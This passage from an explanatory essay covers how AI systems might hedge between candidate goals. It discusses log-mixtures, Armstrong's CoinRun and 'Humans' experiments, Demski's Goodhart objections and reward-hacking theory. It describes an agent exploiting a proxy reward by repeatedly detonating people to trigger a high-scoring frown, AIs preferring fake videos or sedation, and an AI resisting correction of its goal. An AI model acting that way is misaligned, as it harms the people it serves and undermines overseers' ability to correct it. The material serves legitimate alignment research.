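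A happy person on film can count toward both R1 and R2. Suppose that filming someone costs nothing extra and yields 600 clips. If the AI spends x units on filmed people and the rest on synthetic videos, R2 is 100,000 − 400x, and log R1 + log R2 keeps rising until x reaches 100. The AI ends up with 100 happy people and 60,000 videos, more of both than the equal split's 50 people and 50,000 videos. Delegates who would otherwise hold a lottery should also accept this plan, since it gives both sides more than they could expect from the lottery.

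An agent that maximises the plain sum of the raw scores still chooses synthetic videos, because they add 1,000 points per unit, compared with 601 for a filmed person. If the goals are rescaled, maximising the sum leads it to favour filmed people. The size of the gain depends on the footage. If each person yielded only one clip, the prudent mix would still be just over 50 units for people and the rest for synthetic videos.

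Weighted sums can produce caution in the same way when a careful plan costs little. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. Other objects stand in the way, and the robot has learned that people value about one in six of them, at a tenth of the value of the baby. Its best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of

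−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.3

If the robot learns that people value one object in three, the same route scores about −15.7, and a longer route that crushes only one object becomes better. The robot never finds out which objects matter, but it can protect most of them at once by taking the longer route.

Goals can also conflict. In another of Armstrong's variations, one square gives 1.5 points under "left" and −0.1 under "right". A robot that maximizes the weighted sum goes there because the expected reward is about 0.70 per turn, even though under "right" this square is worse than getting nothing. A sum of logarithms would rule the square out, since a negative number has no logarithm.

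To find gains from trade, an AI also has to consider its decisions together. Suppose it has a second budget of 100 units in a place where storage is scarce, so a unit buys either one happy person or only 10 videos. If it applies the prudent mix to each budget separately, it splits each one equally between people and videos and produces 100 happy people and 50,500 videos in total. If it considers the budgets together, it spends the second entirely on people and the first entirely on videos, which produces the same 100 happy people but 100,000 videos.

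Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this sensitivity as another drawback of the bargaining approach. Ideally, an agent would treat all its decisions as one enormous decision, but that is impractical, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. A weighted sum with a fixed scale avoids this problem as long as the decisions do not affect each other.

### How diminishing returns keep the robot moving

Armstrong gets the original left–right robot to compromise by changing its goals instead of how it combines them. After n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1) points instead of 1. These returns diminish very slowly, to 0.30 points after 10 turns, 0.13 after 1,000 and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong also assumes that the robot values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Otherwise it might plan to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right,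 and there would be no best policy.

Under these assumptions, the robot returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither goal has probability 0. While the robot stays on the left, the reward for another turn there keeps falling towards 0, but the reward for a turn on the right stays the same. Eventually the difference is large enough to make up for the lower probability of "right" and the turn lost in crossing. The robot then crosses and stays on the right until the same thing happens in reverse.

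A robot that crosses infinitely often may still wait a very long time before its first crossing. Ignoring any loss from crossing, a robot that is 90% sure of "left" would first leave after about 3,000 turns. If it were 99% sure, it would take more than 10⁴² turns.

The AI will take even longer to switch from videos to happy people if videos need few resources to make. Suppose the reward for each further happy person and each further video diminishes in this way, the AI adds the raw scores, and one unit of resources makes either one happy person or 1,000 videos. After n videos, another unit spent on videos is worth about 1,000/(log n + 1), compared with 1 for the first happy person. Videos remain the better choice until n has 434 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80. Such mild diminishing returns can protect R1 in a finite universe only if the AI also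 puts the goals on a comparable scale. With log R, each further unit is worth about 1/R, which falls much faster.

### What justifies the logarithm

The logarithm could reflect a belief about what people value. Armstrong argues that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as one with both, and that a universe without people is a failure rather than just the zero point of a scale. If people care less about each additional happy person once there are very many, log R1 may describe what they want better than R1 does. An agent that maximises the probability-weighted sum of the logarithms is then maximising expected reward in the ordinary way.

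But even this justification is hard to satisfy, because it depends on where the count of happy people starts. If each additional happy person matters less, the count should include people who were happy before the AI existed. As the example with 100 existing people showed, a logarithm that counts them can leave the AI with no reason to help anyone new. If the AI's goal counts only its own contribution, the equal split returns, but the diminishing returns no longer come from what people believe about the world as a whole.

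The logarithm could also be a precaution that the designers add from outside. They may think that each happy person matters as much as the last, but still not want the AI to stake everything on its best guess. Armstrong is wary of such precautions because, for example, worst-case rules leave out what the designers know about trade-offs. If only one of a trillion trillion things is essential and the AI can't tell which, a worst-case rule makes the AI treat them all as essential. He argues that if designers have a good reason to expect a cautious rule to work, they can build that reason into the candidate goals and weigh it against everything else. He concedes that this argument is not fully proven, and that a cruder rule might be safer in practice if people are bad at describing all their preferences.

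*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows how caution can be part of the goal itself. An AI has a budget to spread over 1,005 things. It knows that people value five of them and 100 of the rest, but not which 100. Some of the uncertain things take 40 times as much of the budget to improve. If the goal is to maximise the average of the things people value, the AI spends almost nothing on these. If the goal is to maximise the lowest of the valued things, neglecting even one of these could ruin the whole outcome. When there are 40 of them, the chance that people value at least one is over 98%, so the AI has to look after practically all 1,005 things. The AI maximises an expected value in both cases, but the second goal includes the belief that people need every part of what they value.

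In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Scott Garrabrant justifies this way of averaging without relying on diminishing returns or fear of mistakes. He imagines having 100 dollars and believing that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Someone offers him even odds on either side. To maximise his expected money, he should bet all of it on heads, which would leave the version of himself that sees tails with nothing.

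Garrabrant would rather treat the heads version as the owner of 60 dollars and the tails version as the owner of 40. Each bets on its own outcome, the bets partly cancel, and he ends up betting 20 dollars on heads. This bet also maximises the expected logarithm of his money. By the same reasoning, R1 and R2 would each own a share of the AI's budget equal to its probability.

An advantage of the policy is that grouping people together doesn't change their net bet. If a friend also has 100 dollars and thinks there is a 90% chance of tails, she bets 80 dollars on tails, and together they bet a net 60 dollars on tails. A single person with 200 dollars and the average of their beliefs would bet the same amount. But the comparison with ownership is weaker for goals, because the person who sees tails would be Garrabrant himself, whereas nobody loses anything if R2 gets no resources and turns out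 to be a misreading. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later attempt to restate Garrabrant's approach, found many open questions in it.

If people really do want R1 and value each happy person equally, hedging has a price. Suppose the AI is 75% sure of R1 and both goals run from 0 to 1. By committing to R1, it can expect to achieve 0.75 of what people want. By dividing its budget 75–25, it can expect

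0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The difference of 0.125 is the largest average loss from this kind of hedging when there are two goals and no plan serves both. But the agent always serves the intended goal to some extent. With many more candidates, each goal's share can become very small. Abram Demski disputes, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, that representing uncertainty about the goal is enough to prevent a powerful AI from pursuing the wrong thing too far.

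Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism, in which a very unlikely theory with enormous stakes determines what a person does. Their example is someone who is almost certain that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. In the budget example, maximizing the plain sum puts the whole budget into videos even if R2 has only a 1% chance of being correct, while maximizing the weighted logarithms puts one unit into videos.

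In a discussion with Armstrong, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that kept hedging and never resolved its uncertainty could waste astronomical resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong answered that people could accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong goal, especially if the value of further resources diminishes, as he believes it does.

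Wei Dai also worried about what would happen if people later worked out what they wanted. An AI whose permanent goal was the mixture would have no reason to help them find out, and might try to stop them from changing its goal. If they decided on R1 alone and told the AI to spend the whole budget on people, log R2 would fall to minus infinity, so an AI maximising log R1 + log R2 would rate this correction as the worst possible outcome.

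## Experiments with agents that hold two candidate goals

An AI can divide its efforts between R1 and R2 only if it has formulated both. Armstrong has tried to get two small game-playing agents to do this. Each learned from data that fit more than one goal, produced a second candidate goal when its situation changed, and then acted on a mixture of the two.

### ACE on CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the far right learns to run right and ignores the coin when it is elsewhere. Armstrong and four co-authors describe in the paper *CoinRun* how they used ACE, Aligned AI's algorithm, to correct this. They knew of no earlier work that had applied diversification, the approach behind DivDis, to an agent that learns from rewards.

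The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right and recorded which situations brought a reward. Each record held the last two images of the screen, to show movement, and a grey bar whose shade indicated the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no information about rewards in these levels. ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

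The researchers tested two ways of using this pair. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two functions. For the other agent, a person chose which of two images showed success, each image being typical of a high score under one function. This choice gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own coin function as the reward. The standard agent had trained for 200 million time steps, so extra practice alone probably explains little of the difference between these last two agents.

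The baseline in the table is a program that moves right and jumps at random. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

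*CoinRun* describes the best result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This figure compares gains over the baseline, which were 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 points for the standard agent. The ACE agent got about 21% more coins than the standard agent. It missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, compared with 40.9% for the standard agent.

Subtracting a baseline makes sense because an agent that just runs right will pass through the coin in more than half of the levels. But the researchers think the standard agent's small gain may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. If so, the standard agent wasn't seeking the coin, and a multiple of its gain is a poor measure of how much better ACE is at seeking it. A plainer comparison is the share of all levels in which each agent got the coin, which was 12.57 percentage points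 higher for ACE with one human choice than for the standard agent. The prudent agent achieved half of this increase without asking anyone. These scores also aren't directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

The agents' behaviour gives better evidence that ACE changed the goal than the ratio does. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, monsters stood near the coin. The standard agent stayed stuck on the left, but the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin before the monsters came close.

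### Why an average was enough in CoinRun

The prudent agent took a plain average of its two goals' scores, a method that can lead an AI to neglect one goal completely. Averaging helped in CoinRun because both goals are easy to satisfy in full. The researchers defined one goal as giving a point the first time the agent reaches the right-hand end, and the other as giving a point the first time it gets the coin. Suppose the agent has reached the wall at the right-hand end and can see the coin it left behind. If it stays there, it earns no more points, and its average score remains (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. If it goes back for the coin, its average rises to (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

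R2 has no such limit, because each additional video adds to the score. The CoinRun result supports acting on both candidate goals, but it does not test log R1 + log R2, because the agent used no logarithms and neither goal could grow without limit.

The paper reports only how often each agent got the coin, so we can't tell how much the prudent agent gave up at the right-hand end, or whether it usually served both goals in the same level or chose one of them.

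### How far the CoinRun result can be trusted

The test covered a single game, and the paper gives one score for each agent without showing how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Some of the differences between agents might therefore be due to luck in training, though not to the choice of levels, since the test used 50,000 of them. Outsiders can't check this because ACE is proprietary.

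Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that a patent was pending and added the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". Armstrong told him that the agent had already made good progress on half of the 50 levels, and that the company wanted it to find the right goal the first time it saw unfamiliar data. Kahn also wrote that ACE tests which of its two hypotheses better explains the new data. In the published experiment, however, the new levels contained no rewards that could favour either hypothesis, and a person chose between them. The researchers left automatic selection to later papers.

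Even a well-chosen benchmark can mislead if the algorithm has already seen similar situations. In a footnote to *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) says that ACE separated "darkness" from "tankiness" in a recreation of the story about tanks and clouds. But he points out that an ordinary image classifier could probably pass the same test if it had already seen enough tanks and forests in all kinds of weather, because it would not need to extend a concept to an unfamiliar situation. He concludes that researchers must control what information an algorithm can use, as well as how they design the benchmark.

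In the same essay, Armstrong defends keeping such methods secret. He expects that solving the problem would also make AI systems more capable, so he thinks the research is better done at a company that can keep its methods private than at a university. He also proposes that an independent ethics board own the methods and be able to block their use, though he doubts the board would have much power if employees were ready to continue the work elsewhere. Almost three years after the CoinRun paper, he was still presenting the general method as a research goal, and his plan listed solutions to each part of the problem, demonstrated in toy examples, as things to be achieved.

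When Armstrong announced the CoinRun result on a forum in November 2023, a commenter questioned whether a dangerous AI would need such a method. The commenter argued that an AI able to do science would notice that the coin had moved and that its past rewards fit two goals. It would give the goals roughly equal probabilities, then try each one or ask a person. An AI unable to do this would also be unable to improve itself much, so it would be less dangerous unless somebody gave it control of weapons or it was extraordinarily persuasive.

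Trying each goal would not have helped in the 50 levels that the agent explored, because it got no reward for achieving either one. Asking which goal was intended would have helped, but an AI has a reason to ask only if its goal depends on the answer. In his 2026 essay, Armstrong adds that learning about the world is in one respect easier than extending human values, because science can abandon a concept that stops working, as it abandoned vitalism. An AI meant to prevent human suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering, so it has to redefine it, which involves moral choices that observation doesn't settle.

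### A game with a misleading score bar

Armstrong's later experiment is closer to the problem with the videos. It used a simple game called "Humans", in which people fleeing danger enter the screen on the left and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they die. One key makes the person furthest to the right drill through the obstacle in front of them. Another makes that person explode, which removes nearby obstacles but kills the person and anyone close by. The true reward is the number of people saved. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue, and a large yellow frowning face appears after each explosion to warn the player against causing another.

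A human played the game well several times, and the data marked each moment when a person was saved. The agent trained a network to recognise these moments from the ten frames before and the ten frames after. The network was almost perfect on recordings it had not trained on.

But the network had mostly learned to detect the growth of the yellow bar. Armstrong showed this with artificial recordings that separated the bar's growth from a person's escape, two events that always happened together in the real game. The network seldom signaled a reward when a person escaped and the bar stayed still. It did so much more often when the bar grew although nobody had escaped. The bar records the rescue, much as a video records someone's happiness.

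This reading caused no trouble until the agent began to play for itself. The frowning face, which was meant to discourage explosions, covered the score bar with yellow, and the network gave this a much higher score than either a real rescue or the normal growth of the bar. The agent therefore learned to press the explosion key repeatedly, which killed everyone. When Armstrong trained the network several times, the explosion itself did not always produce a high score, but the face always did.

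### Detecting and correcting the mistake

The agent had no general knowledge of people, faces or explosions, and nobody told it which features mattered. It looked for errors by comparing the moments that earned rewards in the human's games with the moments that earned high scores in its own. If its games were full of high-scoring moments that looked nothing like the rewarded moments in the human's games, it might have been exploiting an error.

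Any two sets of images differ somehow, so the comparison needed a baseline. Armstrong split the images of each kind of reward into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, which gave four sets of about 400 images. A classifier learned to tell the human's rewards from the agent's in its first pass through the images, but took longer to tell the lower levels from the higher ones. The two kinds of reward therefore differed more than the levels did.

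This does not prove that the agent behaved wrongly, because it might have found an unfamiliar but excellent way of saving people, or an irrelevant detail of the images might have changed. The agent could have stopped and shown both kinds of moment to a person. Armstrong wanted to see how far it could get without help, so he had it train a second reward function on the original data, adding the suspicious moments as examples of low reward. The new function represents what the reward would be if the first one were wrong.

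An agent trained on this corrected reward pressed the drilling key constantly, which is almost the best possible strategy. The classifier also couldn't easily distinguish the agent's high-scoring moments from those in the human's games. The agent now had two candidate rewards, a proxy that led to behaviour unlike its training data and a corrected one that led to familiar behaviour.

Familiar behaviour is not always best. Because the procedure marks every suspicious moment as bad, the second function would have given explosions no value even if they had been a better new way of saving people. The agent would then have kept drilling and saved fewer people than it could have. That would be much less bad than killing everyone, but an agent that always rejected its own discoveries in this way could never improve much on its teacher.

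### Five ways of combining the rewards

Armstrong then trained agents on five combinations of the proxy and the corrected reward. Two used the worst-case rule, one taking the lower reward at every moment and the other taking the lower total for the whole game. The other three were weighted sums of the normalised rewards, with equal weights, double weight on the corrected reward, or double weight on the proxy.

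| What the agent maximised | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrected reward alone | Saved people in almost every case |
| Lower reward at each moment | Saved people in almost every case |
| Lower total for the whole game | Saved people in almost every case |
| Sum with double weight on the corrected reward | Almost as good |
| Sum with equal weights | In between, with very uneven results |
| Sum with double weight on the proxy | Disastrous |

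Taking the lower reward at each moment works here because an explosion scores high under the proxy but low under the corrected reward, so the lower of the two is low. A rescue moves the yellow bar and also satisfies the corrected reward, so it earns something under both. Taking the lower total over the whole game could in principle have allowed some explosions, if the proxy total was the lower one and explosions raised it, but the agent using this rule also saved almost everyone.

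Invented figures show why the weights mattered so much. Suppose that, after normalisation, killing everyone scores 1 under the proxy and 0 under the corrected reward, while saving everyone scores 0.3 under the proxy and 1 under the corrected reward. The weighted averages are as follows.

| Weights | Killing everyone | Saving everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Double weight on the corrected reward | 0.33 | 0.77 |
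| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Double weight on the proxy | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, saving everyone is only slightly better than blowing everyone up, so an agent that happens to learn about explosions early may settle on them. Armstrong's equal mix behaved roughly this way. Its results varied widely, which he attributes to the tension between the two goals.

The worst-case rules required no weights but depended on a good second candidate. If the second function had also given high scores to the frowning face, the lower of the two rewards would have been high for explosions too.

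### Whether the agent learned what a rescue is

Armstrong published the game's code, and a reader used it to examine the corrected reward more closely and posted the results as a comment. This was one person's informal check, but it changes how much the experiment seems to show.

The reader tested the reward functions on two kinds of altered frames. In the bar-only test, the score bar moved although nobody had been saved, so a function that had learned to recognize rescues should give a low reward. In the frozen-bar test, somebody was saved but the bar stayed still, so the reward should be high. The original proxy gave 0.578 on the bar-only test and the corrected reward function gave 0.597, while both gave nearly 0 on the frozen-bar test. The correction had stopped the agent from killing people, but the network apparently still relied on the bar. This was true for every number of negative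 examples the reader tried, up to the 720 that Armstrong had used.

The reader's explanation is that the negative examples all came from the agent's own games, where nobody is saved without the bar moving, so no example can show that the rescue matters and the bar doesn't. Negative examples can rule out the frowning face but can't teach the network to recognise a rescue. An agent with the corrected reward would presumably go wrong again if it found another way to move the bar.

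Adding positive examples worked better. The reader redrew frames of real rescues so that the bar stayed still, and marked them as rewarded. As few as 40 of these frames raised the score on the frozen-bar test above 0. The score on the bar-only test fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although the reader had never marked a bar-only frame as unrewarded. Both changes appeared in levels the network had not trained on. A score of 0.191 means the bar still had some influence, and the comment gives no measure of how much the results varied between training runs.

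Whoever redrew the frames had to know already that the bar was only a display, and had to be able to change it without changing the rescue. For the happy videos, the equivalent example would be a happy person whom nobody films, marked as a success. Trainers can't make that example by editing a video.

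## When a mixture of goals fails to protect the intended one

Each mixture described so far had two or three candidate goals, one of which was exactly what people wanted. A powerful AI might have far more candidates, and the intended goal might be badly described or missing.

### A very long list of candidates

Suppose that 50 yes-or-no details distinguish the possible goals, such as whether the happy person has to be real, whether she has to be alive already and whether the camera has to see her face. There are then 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If the AI considers them equally likely, maximizes the probability-weighted sum of their logarithms, and can serve only one of them with each unit of its budget, every candidate gets 1/2⁵⁰ of the budget. If the whole budget could make all eight billion people on Earth happy, R1's share would be enough for 0.000007 of a person. If it could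 make 10³⁰ people happy, R1's share would be enough for nearly 900 trillion. A tiny share may therefore be worth a lot if the AI has the resources of many galaxies, but with only Earth's resources it wouldn't be enough to make even one person happy.

Candidates that differ only slightly usually don't compete like this. If only two of the details matter to people, 2⁴⁸ candidates get both right, which is a quarter of the total, as in the earlier example with 20 details. If one happy person counts equally under all of these, log x appears in the mix 2⁴⁸ times, with a weight of 1/2⁵⁰ each time. These terms add up to ¼ log x, so the AI spends a quarter of its budget on happy people, and nobody has to sort the candidates into groups first. R1's share collapses only if satisfying one candidate does nothing to satisfy similar ones, for example if each candidate counts only people whose happiness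 matches its exact description.

In that case, designers could group near-identical candidates and give each group the same weight. With one group for people and one for videos, R1's group would get half the budget. If the designers split the videos into three groups, for genuine recordings, synthetic clips and whatever raters would mark as "happy", R1's group would get a quarter. R1's share therefore depends on how the designers draw the groups. To draw them well, they need to know which differences matter to people, and the examples did not settle that.

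Weighting the candidates by simplicity would not remove this choice, because a goal's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) also make this point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

### When the other goals outvote R1

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski makes a more general objection. He argues that if every goal on the AI's list is slightly wrong, a weighted mixture of them is also a slightly wrong goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. The mixture might be closer to the intended goal and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why it should fail less badly in the end.

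An AI that maximizes a weighted sum of goals can neglect R1 even when R1 is the most likely candidate. Suppose the AI rescales its goals to run from 0 to 1 and gives R1 a probability of 40%, R2 30% and the label reading 30%. Convincing fakes completely satisfy both R2 and the label reading, so they score 0.6. Making people happy off camera satisfies only R1 and scores 0.4, so the AI makes fakes. A goal's weight sets the rate at which the AI trades that goal against the others, but doesn't reserve any resources for it.

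Demski's first estimate is that R1 needs a weight of more than one half to be sure of any consideration. Let w be its weight and r its score under the plan the AI chooses. The AI could always have chosen the best plan for R1, which is worth at least w. The chosen plan is worth at most wr + (1 − w), even if it is perfect for every other goal. Therefore

wr + (1 − w) ≥ w, so r ≥ 2 − 1/w

A weight of 0.5 guarantees R1 none of its best possible score, a weight of 0.6 guarantees a third, and a weight of 0.9 guarantees 89%. Demski mentions that if the goals were multiplied together, with the weights as exponents, reducing one of them to zero would never be worthwhile. This is equivalent to the log mix, and he expects it to have its own problems.

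The estimate describes the worst case. Demski expects the plausible candidates to overlap, because they all got their weight by fitting the same data. But they overlap mostly on plans similar to ones people have already judged. There are far more unfamiliar plans, and the candidates' scores for those differ more. A search for the highest total is therefore likely to find a strange plan that most candidates score extremely highly, even if a few score it very low.

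A commenter replied that an AI in this position would ask a person first, because an answer is most valuable when the candidate goals conflict. Demski accepts this for moderately capable systems. But no answer is worth unlimited resources, so at some point the AI will stop investigating and optimise whatever mixture remains.

In the same discussion, Demski considers an AI that thinks its goal is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has enough metal for 100 of either. Making only paperclips or only staples then has an expected score of 50. The AI could also make objects that work as both, which would each score a point under either goal. It will do this if it can make more than 50 of them, which requires each to take less than twice as much metal as a paperclip. If they take more, the AI will use all its metal for one of the two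 goals.

The commenter answered that uncertainty about happiness is often uncertainty about its causes, which makes it more likely that one solution serves both goals. Suppose an AI can't tell whether people want endorphins (chemicals the brain releases during pleasure) or satisfying lives. People with satisfying lives produce endorphins too, so improving lives serves both goals, while drugging rats serves only the first. The commenter conceded that the AI might still drug the rats if that produced endorphins with far fewer resources, just as maximising the plain sum of R1 and R2 led to easily made synthetic clips instead of videos of happy people.

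Armstrong replied that Demski's threshold of one half applies only if R1 is roughly proportional to the resources spent on it. If people suffer a steep loss when something essential is missing, a much smaller weight on R1 can be enough. Suppose R1 rises from 0 to 1 with the share of the budget spent on people, but falls to −100 if that share is below 1%. When R1 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, spending nothing on people scores 0 and spending 1% scores about 0.99. Spending that 1% lowers R2's score by only 0.01, so the AI will do it if R1's weight is above about 1%.

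The protection covers little beyond the essential minimum. Once the AI has avoided the loss, spending the other 99% of the budget on people would add only 0.01 to R1's rescaled score, so the AI will spend it on videos unless it is about 99% sure that R1 is the intended goal. The designers also have to know that the steep loss exists and include it in the goal. Demski agreed that a further assumption is needed but was reluctant to make one about resources. Armstrong did not claim that such information would solve the problem completely.

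### When the intended goal is missing

All these calculations assume that R1 is on the list, an assumption called realisability. Demski thinks it is unrealistic because an AI is a small part of the world and can't represent everything about it. Without realisability, more evidence may not bring the AI's beliefs closer to the truth. They could keep swinging between several wrong goals as the evidence favours one and then another.

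The AI's expected scores can also be systematically wrong. For example, plans with expected scores above 0.99 might turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner, which corrects its estimates using its past errors, would lower its scores for such plans and might then prefer a plan it had scored at 0.98. Demski thinks calibration helps with errors that recur, but the AI has no record of errors for extreme plans it has hardly ever tried.

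Armstrong accepts that his approach needs realisability. He tries to secure it by defining the intended goal as the result of a specified process for working out what people prefer, and by making the set of possible goals large enough to include every result the process could produce. A larger set is more likely to include R1, but it also tends to give R1 less weight.

Another commenter suggested that the true goal need not be on the list if every plan it would rule out is also ruled out by at least one goal that is. One flawed goal might rule out fake videos, for instance, while another rules out drugging people. This works only if any single goal can veto a plan. In a weighted sum, high scores on the other goals can outweigh one goal's low score. But if every goal on a very long list has a veto, the AI may have no plan left that it can carry out.

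### When R1 is only roughly right

Even a large share of the budget protects only the AI's version of R1. Suppose this version counts anyone who feels content. With one unit of its budget, the AI can give one person a good life or keep 20 people in a drugged stupor. Under log R1 + log R2, it still spends 50 of its 100 units on people, but only to drug them. Nobody gets a good life, and the result is 1,000 sedated people and 50,000 videos.

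A better version of R1 would help if the AI had it as a separate candidate. Suppose the AI gives equal weight to three goals: contentment of any kind, good lives and videos. If s, f and v are the units that it spends on sedation, good lives and videos, it maximises

log (20s + f) + log f + log v

The AI then spends about 35 units on good lives, 32 on sedation and 33 on videos. The new candidate improves the result considerably, but the AI still sedates about 630 people because the flawed version remains in the mixture.

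Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, an AI has a single concept of happiness that matches the human one in ordinary cases but differs from it in extreme ones. In the other, the AI never pursued happiness, but acquired several unrelated goals that happened to balance during training, so it behaved as if it were trying to make people happy. Becoming more capable or entering a new environment could upset that balance.

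Soares also uses the comparison with evolution and contraceptives, but to illustrate the second case. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for the inventors of condoms to misinterpret. He suggests that an AI could have both faults at once. It might devote most of the universe to memory and energy for unrelated tasks, and a small part to drugged creatures that are only roughly human.

A log mix does not fix the second fault. To calculate log R1, a system needs R1 as a function it can evaluate, and a collection of drives that happened to add up to the right behaviour does not contain such a function. Soares advises against giving an AI happiness as a goal.

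### Goods that no candidate mentions

People value many things besides happiness, and neither R1 nor R2 includes friendship or freedom. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose goal covers only some of the things a person values. All these goods compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every good that its goal leaves out is at its lowest level in that state, because otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking a little more from one of them.

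The same reasoning applies to the mix, because log R1 + log R2 rises whenever R1 or R2 rises. If both candidates leave out freedom, and freedom competes with happiness and videos for resources, an AI that maximises the mix will reduce freedom to its minimum. Another candidate helps only if it includes something the others leave out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best outcome has all four at 5, for a total of 20. But the designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal they give the system, since well-being is hard to measure.

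Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2 and the other two goods at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. The true total rises at first because the system shifts resources from plentiful goods to scarce ones. It peaks at 20, when all four levels are 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are each at 7.1 and the other two have fallen to 0, for a total of 14.1. Anyone who evaluated the system early on would have seen it improving.

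The minimum is 0 in this version, but some goods can become far worse than merely absent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true total can fall below any given number if an omitted good can fall far enough. Their theorem assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

Critics of such models reply that many things people value are hard to separate in practice. Increasing one may increase the others unless the AI is very capable, and more capable AIs may also learn more accurate goals. If an AI's goals become accurate faster than it gains the ability to separate these things, errors in its goals might never become serious.

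As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having the robot hold every unmentioned good at its current level. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain, but nobody knows how to make a robot do this for a large and unknown set of goods. They also consider having people keep revising the goal. In the worst case, this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned good for a tiny gain in its score, and people would have to switch it off immediately.

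The result is better if the robot never wastes resources, so that whatever it takes from one good goes to another. People should then mention the goods that currently add the most value for each unit of resources. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four levels reach 5. At that point, people should stop the robot or change its goal. In the model, regularly revising the goal while keeping the levels of the unmentioned goods fixed leads to the best possible outcome. But the robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must let them change its goal.

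Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, also examines when maximising a simplified goal is harmful. Cross and colleagues take up Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that leave something out. They show that a goal can include every good and still go badly wrong by trading the goods off at the wrong rates. In the content example, a goal could include all four goods but weight revenue so heavily that the system raises revenue to 10 and reduces the rest to 0. The true total would then be 10, half the best possible total.

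In another of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of positions. Its values match people's for three of them, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there would be about a million combinations, and one wrong value could be enough for a disaster. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such goals exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

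### When a substitute goal is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a substitute for the true goal would be completely safe to optimise. They call two goals unhackable if no change of policy improves the result under one while worsening it under the other. In their example, a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values all three equally. A goal that includes only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

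A substitute goal that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This is no longer true if the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the attic, which scores 1 under both the true goal and the substitute. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.9, which scores 1.9 under the true goal but only 0.9 under the substitute. Switching from the second policy to the first would raise the substitute score but leave the kitchen uncleaned.

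Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A weighted sum of R1 and R2 is therefore hackable with respect to R1 whenever the sum and R1 rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same value. The log mix is also hackable in the budget example, because moving from 60 units for people to 50 raises the mix but makes ten fewer people happy.

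The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of goals as hackable even if they conflict only over a policy that no training process would find. They give the example of a dishwashing robot whose goal would give no credit for solving climate change, which hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes. If an agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some unhackable substitutes always exist, except in trivial cases. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the policies available to an agent or limit how far it optimises.

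### Goals that oppose each other

R1 and R2 compete for resources, but making a video does not in itself make anyone unhappy. Other goals are directly opposed. For example, Armstrong's left–right robot chose a square worth 1.5 points under "left" and −0.1 under "right". It would still choose that square over the ordinary left square if the loss under "right" were as much as 0.5 points.

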